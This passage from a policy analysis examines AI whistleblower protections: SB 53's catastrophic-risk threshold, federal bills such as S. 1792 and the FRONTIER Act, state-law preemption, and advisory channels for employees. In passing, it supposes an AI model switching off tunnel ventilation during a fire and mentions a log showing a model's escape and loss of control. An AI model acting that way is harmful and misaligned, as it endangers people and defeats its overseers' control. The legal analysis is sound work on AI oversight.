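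Employers have a legitimate interest in knowing what the law forbids, and two reasonable managers could disagree about whether a danger is "substantial". SB 53's threshold of "more than 50 people" is more specific, but it doesn't help managers who can't estimate how many people a model might hurt. Managers also don't need to know whether a report meets the definition unless they want to punish the person who made it. A company that investigates every safety report and retaliates against nobody complies with both kinds of law.

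These arguments support limits on who may report, to whom and with what evidence much more strongly than they support including a minimum number of deaths in the definition of catastrophic risk.

### What vague wording costs employees

Removing the number would create a problem for employees too. Someone who fears that a model could help cause 5,000 deaths in one attack can be confident that the harm would meet SB 53's casualty figure, even if other parts of the definition are uncertain. Under a "substantial and specific danger" test, they would have to predict whether a judge will consider the danger too speculative. Gitau and colleagues point out that federal courts have been interpreting the phrase for three decades, which helps, but none of those decisions settles how likely an AI disaster has to be for a report to be protected.

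Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher writing for Tech Policy Press, criticizes SB 53 because employers look for phrases and qualifications in whistleblower laws that they can interpret narrowly. She recommends S. 1792 as the better model, but her criticism applies to that bill too, since an employer's lawyer could dispute the meaning of "specific", "substantial" and "appropriately". Colorado's wording has fewer qualifications, but "security" could cover anything from national defence to a stolen password.

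Legislators could use both approaches. A statute might protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, and add that a foreseeable and material risk to more than 50 people always counts as one. The threshold would then guarantee protection for reports of the largest dangers without excluding reports of smaller ones. The tunnel engineer would still face some uncertainty, but could make an argument that SB 53 doesn't currently allow.

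### Making the current law easier to use

States could reduce uncertainty without changing any definition. The California Attorney General could publish examples of reports that the office thinks the danger clause covers, including borderline ones about an attack by a gang that supervises the model, a failure that spreads across several hospitals, or a log that might show an escape. Courts wouldn't have to follow this guidance, but an employee who relied on it would have a stronger argument that their belief was reasonable, much as Contreras did after an official told him his employer might be breaking the law. Badly chosen examples could backfire, because employers would cite them against anyone whose case looked different.

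Confidential advice could help an employee decide whether to send a report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI also helps them find lawyers, some of whom work for free. The tunnel engineer could ask a fire-safety specialist how many people might die if ventilation failed during a fire, without mentioning the company or its model. It would be harder to discuss in general terms whether the model will actually switch off the fans. SB 53's danger clause doesn't list outside experts as recipients, so an employee who shared test results to get a better answer would be taking a risk. A legislature could fix this by protecting employees who disclose information to a lawyer or an approved adviser to get advice about a report.

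Without waiting for new legislation, a large developer could open SB 53's anonymous channel to all staff, contractors and evaluators, and accept any safety concern. No secrets would leave the company, and no official would have to sort the reports. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee the channel, independently of executives and the legal team. A wider channel would get the tunnel warning to people who could fix the fans, but it wouldn't give the engineer a legal claim if a manager retaliated. A company that wanted people to use the channel would also have to promise not to punish them, preferably in a contract they could enforce.

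More detailed duties for companies would also help, because employees could report more dangers as violations. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only "in cursory and general terms". If a regulator set minimum requirements for frameworks, a missing test could become a clear violation. These requirements would do little to protect reports of dangers below the catastrophic threshold, which frameworks don't have to cover.

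### Where the federal proposals stand

S. 1792 has made little visible progress. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists no action since the bill's introduction. The House has a matching bill, H.R. 3460. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the defence-bill amendment had the best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. But both chambers have to accept the amendment's wording, so employees can't rely on it unless it appears in the final act.

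Nothing in S. 1792 would override state law. The bill would add a federal claim, with reinstatement and double back pay, to whatever protection an employee already had. But the only legal violations it covers are federal ones, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would still depend on California's statutes, unless the breach also involved a danger or security lapse that the bill covered.

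Other proposals, including the Great American AI Act, would replace some state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released the Act as a discussion draft for comment in mid-2026. Its whistleblower section would protect reports of violations of federal law, but not reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock calls this a serious defect, since California and other states already protect employees who report violations. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk omits the "single incident" requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but that wouldn't help employees who are protected only when they report violations.

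For three years, the draft would also bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". SB 53's duties to publish a framework and report incidents would almost certainly be covered. Its danger clause might survive because it regulates how companies treat employees rather than how they build models. But an employer could argue that the clause applies only to frontier developers and is meant to influence their safety work. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, which leaves room for either argument. The general whistleblower laws of California, New York and Illinois should remain enforceable, since the draft exempts laws of general application.

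In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), uses the same figures as SB 53, restores the single-incident test, and adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of model behaviours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section.

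The bill could still make some reports easier. It counts a loss of control or theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and an employee could have reported a failure to do so as a violation. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though the tunnel wouldn't qualify as one. The Secretary could then act on a warning about a danger that broke no law, a power California's Attorney General doesn't clearly have.

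According to the summary, the FRONTIER Act's override covers state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The summary describes the override as a ban on "new" obligations, but also as aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, which are already law. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three subjects, so California's danger clause, which has its own definition in the Labor Code, would have a good chance of surviving.

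The violation route would change more. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups opposed any deal that traded state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection, because the problems employees reported "would no longer be violations of a law". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that objection by creating federal duties, and California's general statute also protects reports of federal violations. But the general statute has the trade-secret exception, which covered employees can now avoid by reporting a breach of SB 53 under section 1107.1. The bill also gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so if the override began immediately, employees might have no framework duty to rely on in the meantime.

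Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company considered the override wording "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. Until it does, it is unclear whether the bill would affect SB 53's whistleblower clause.

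None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its introduction and referral to two committees. Democrats have also started to offer alternatives. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
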